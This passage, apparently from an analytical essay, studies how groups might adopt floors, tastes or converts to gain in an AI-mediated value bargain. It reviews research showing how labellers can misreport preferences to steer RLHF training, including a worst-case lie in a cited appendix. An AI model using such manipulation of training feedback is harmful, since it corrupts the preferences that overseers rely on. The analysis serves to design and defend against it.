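If both groups adopt floors of 65, trade fails and each keeps 50. If only one does, the other expects 51.4, so it does better by staying flexible.

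Lower floors work differently. If B adopts a floor of 58, it demands 64, the AI agrees about 71% of the time, and A expects 54.3. If A also adopts a floor of 58, the two floors fit within the total, the Nash solution gives each group 60, and the AI has no reason to refuse. A therefore gains 5.7 units by adopting the floor too. If B turns out to be flexible, A loses only about 0.03 units with Yudkowsky's exponent of 1.01. Adopting the floor is therefore worthwhile for A if it thinks there is more than about a 0.6% chance that B has one.

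The refusal rule removes the reward for attacking but leaves the victim worse off, so a group gives up little by hardening to protect itself. Both groups could end up with floors that neither wanted. They would still get 60 units each, but trade would fail if the floors then rose past 60.

The AI could remove the need for insurance by putting the whole loss on B. When it refused, it would carry out the land swap anyway, leave B with farmland and energy worth 50 by B's original values, and give A the other 70. A would then expect 60 against any hardened opponent. But the AI would be taking B's coastline without its consent, which would weaken the promise that each group can always keep its equal share. If the AI refused more often than necessary, A would average more than 60 and so have a reason to get B judged stubborn.

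### Sincere holdouts and reading errors

Now suppose a tenth of groups sincerely hold a floor of 65, whatever the rule. Without the refusal rule, a holdout that meets a flexible group always gets 67.5. With the rule, it gets 67.5 only 57% of the time and otherwise gets 50. It loses 7.5 units on average, but its chance of getting a share it considers acceptable falls from 100% to 57%.

Small errors in reading values can also make adopting a floor worthwhile despite the refusal rule. With an exponent of 1.01, B loses only 0.06 units by adopting a floor of 65, so B would gain from the floor if the AI overestimated B's fair share by a tenth of a unit. With an exponent of 1.5, the AI could overestimate that share by about 2 units before B gained from the floor. The higher exponent reduces A's expected share by only another 0.3, but it cuts a sincere holdout's chance of an acceptable share from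 57% to 43%.

Current methods of learning what people want are far less precise than the gentler rule needs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on two sets of human ratings used in AI research, in which removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. The paper argues that researchers should check whether raters have stable preferences before deciding how to combine them.

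### Adding a cut-off date

Suppose the AI now also applies a cut-off date. If it reads people's earlier values correctly, B's new floor and taste for coastline have no effect. The AI also counts B's converts by the values they held as members of A. Both groups get 60 units, with no refusals and no waste. The table shows the most B can gain by each route, in units measured by its original values.

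| What B adopts | Equal shares and trade alone | With the refusal rule | With a cut-off date as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A floor of up to 70 | 10 | Slight loss | 0 |
| A liking for coastline close to A's | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Converts from a fifth of A's members | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| A wish to do something in its own share that A minds as much as losing 20 units | 10 | Slight loss, but A falls to 40 | 0 |
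| Twice as strong a desire for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Nash solution handles the last row because changes of unit don't affect it. The refusal rule stops a group from gaining through floors, and the cut-off date stops it from gaining through tastes or conversion. New hatred therefore wins B nothing in the bargain, but B's members could still act on it afterwards, so the AI also has to refuse to help anyone use their share to harm others.

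A cut-off date also seems to make the refusal rule unnecessary for old floors, since refusing those deters no one. If the AI honoured them, a group with an old floor of 65 would always get 67.5, and A would get 52.5 instead of 51.4. But B could try to pass off a new floor as an old one. If the AI mistook new floors for old ones 20% of the time, adopting a floor would gain B 1.5 units on average. B would lose nothing when the AI dated the floor correctly, so even rare mistakes would make adoption worthwhile unless converting were a burden. The designers have to choose between refusing sincere old holdouts 43% of the time and leaving a small incentive to pass off new floors as old.

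The date can also let people gain through floors again later, if those whose tastes have changed want to swap land again, so the refusal rule has to cover that second bargain too. Holdouts whose floors are newer than the date do worst. They get 60 units, which they consider unacceptable, and have no chance of more in the main bargain.

### Strategic feedback in training language models

Nobody has run a value bargain, so the closest evidence comes from training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of answers, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Labellers who want different things have a reason to misreport their preferences.

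Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that existing methods reward such lies, including methods that learn each labeller's preferences separately. They assume that a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In one example, answer *a* scores 1/2 on each of two qualities, while answer *b* scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One labeller cares only about the first quality and another only about the second, so *a* has the higher total reward, 1 against 3/4. If the first labeller answers as though she disliked the second quality as much as she likes the first, *a*'s total falls to 1/2. Training then favours *b*, and she gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. Her lie resembles adopted hatred, since she gains by claiming to dislike what the other labeller wants. A similar lie also works against a method that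 maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

The most damaging lie in the appendix to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is harder to foresee. The method chooses between two answers. The first is excellent by the standards of every labeller but one. The second has a little of what the remaining labeller likes and a great deal of a third quality that nobody cares about. He claims to care only about that third quality, so the method picks the second answer. He gains slightly, and everyone else loses almost all the value the first answer would have given them. A reviewer who tried only exaggerated versions of a group's real values would miss an attack like this.

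Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method does *k* times worse than the best possible one, where *k* is the number of labellers. With 100 labellers, it might achieve only 1% of the best total. Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule, then applies impossibility theorems about voting.

The proposed median method is for a more favourable case, in which the model can vary each feature independently. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature and takes the median labeller's figure, allowing for uncertainty. If these estimates were exact, nobody could gain by lying. Estimating from *n* comparisons per labeller introduces errors that can make lying worthwhile, but the upper limit on the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The lies that remain worthwhile exaggerate a labeller's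 real preferences and never reverse them, and the analysis finds that such exaggeration does not make the result worse for the group.

The median method has two limitations in value bargaining. It assumes independence, which dividing land violates because more for B means less for A. It also approaches the best result only if the median is close to the average. If 60% of people value a feature at +1 and 40% at −4, the median is +1 and the average is −1, and asking more people won't close that gap.

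### Later work on combining feedback

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied how to combine preferences that are already known. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that people's utilities are weighted sums of features. They show that settling each question by its own vote is strategyproof, provided more support for an answer never counts against it. Random dictatorship is also strategyproof if the designer fixes each person's chance of selection before anyone reports. A single model can reproduce random dictatorship's average effect on everyone by giving varied answers. But the loss of total welfare has no upper limit, because a majority's mild preferences can override a minority's intense ones.

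The experiments compared rules on people's choices about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and language model responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best total welfare, because the extreme disagreements that produce the worst case did not arise. In the language model data, which covered 2,387 people, each standard rule left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The experiments measure how rules divide welfare but do not test whether anyone would behave strategically.

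Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, is also close to a lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if the training questions resemble those in use, the trained model has the same average effect as picking a labeller at random for each question and following their choice. A labeller with a mild preference might choose the preferred answer 60% of the time, 10 points above an even split. Choosing it every time would move their contribution to 50 points above, five times as far. Absolutism therefore increases a labeller's influence under ordinary RLHF until every labeller is already certain, at which point the method becomes strategyproof. The company also sets the weights when it chooses its labellers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors as a hidden aggregation rule.

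Wojtowicz and colleagues add a guarantee that nobody's welfare falls below a minimum level. In effect, the AI gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. People could exploit this by changing their values, as the following example shows.

Suppose an AI has to settle two questions for groups A and B, and it picks the answers with the highest total value while guaranteeing that neither group does worse than under coin tosses. The groups disagree on the first question, where A's answer is worth 5 to A and −2 to B, compared with a toss. They agree on the second, where the answer they want is worth 3 to each. Choosing both of these answers gives the highest total, with 8 for A and 1 for B, so the guarantee has no effect. If B's members stop caring about the second question, the same answers leave them at −2, and the AI has to toss a coin on the first question to bring them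 up to zero. By their original values, B's members now get 3 instead of 1, while A drops from 8 to 3. B gains by ceasing to value something it was already getting. A designer who adds a guarantee like this to a rule that nobody could exploit therefore has to repeat the whole test.

### How far lying stands in for adopting values

Lying about a value and sincerely adopting it bring the same gain, so proofs that some lies benefit the liar are also warnings about adoption. But all users of a language model get the same model, and no labeller can walk away with a share of it, so labelling has no equivalent of a no-agreement outcome, a threat or a refused deal. This research is therefore most relevant to the common scale and the weights, and least relevant to floors. A weighted sum of features also cannot represent a floor unless the designer makes the floor itself a feature.

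A company can guard against dishonest labellers with contracts, performance tests or questions whose answers it already knows. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that these checks are not feasible with ordinary anonymous users and proposes filtering and weighting their feedback instead. A value bargain includes everyone, and someone who has sincerely adopted a value would pass any honesty test.

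Removing the reward for lying may also move influence elsewhere. *The Alignment Game* (2025) analyses a model in which two parties shape an AI over many rounds of selection. Neither can gain by misreporting what it wants, and influence comes instead from how the process unfolds. The theorem covers only what the parties report, so it does not protect against a party that changes what it wants.

### Signs that a design is failing

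The clearest warning would be a rise in absolutist positions after the designers announce the rules. But absolutism might rise for other reasons, such as fear of AI, so observers should compare questions inside the bargain with questions outside it. Suppose the share of people who would accept no compromise rises from 10% to 18% on land, which the bargain covers, and from 10% to 12% on questions it doesn't cover. The rules then probably caused about 6 points of the 8-point rise on land. Observers should measure values as well as statements, because people may claim to be less willing to compromise without changing what they want.

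*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats labellers as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, and notes that a deployed system changes the feedback it later receives. Observers should therefore look for changes in values that match the rule's weak points. In the example without a refusal rule, B's best floor is just under 70, the most A would concede. Sincere floors would not be expected to cluster at that figure, so a cluster there would suggest that people had adopted them to gain in the bargaining. If B instead came to like coastline as much as farmland, observers would see no absolutism, but the AI's measured gains from trade would fall from 20 units to 10.

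Signs may also appear within movements, which might expel moderates or have leaders who preach absolute demands while compromising freely in their own affairs. It would be suspicious if old documents proving that a creed was always strict suddenly appeared after the designers announced a cut-off date.

If the designers tried the rules in small bargains first, they could also count how often trade failed. When a tenth of groups are sincere holdouts with a floor of 65 and the refusal rule applies, trade should fail in about 9% of bargains. A failure rate of 27% would mean that about three groups in ten had floors. But because small bargains offer small prizes, a low failure rate would be weak evidence of how people would behave when the whole future was at stake.

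The designers need to decide in advance how they will respond to these signs. They could reduce what groups gain by hardening, for example by ignoring all floors newer than the announcement. Making the rules more generous to groups with floors would instead reward hardening together. Each response should apply to every group, including those that did not harden. Some failures would still appear too late. A child whose parents chose a strict upbringing on the day of the announcement would show up in surveys of adults about 18 years later, possibly after the AI had settled the bargain.
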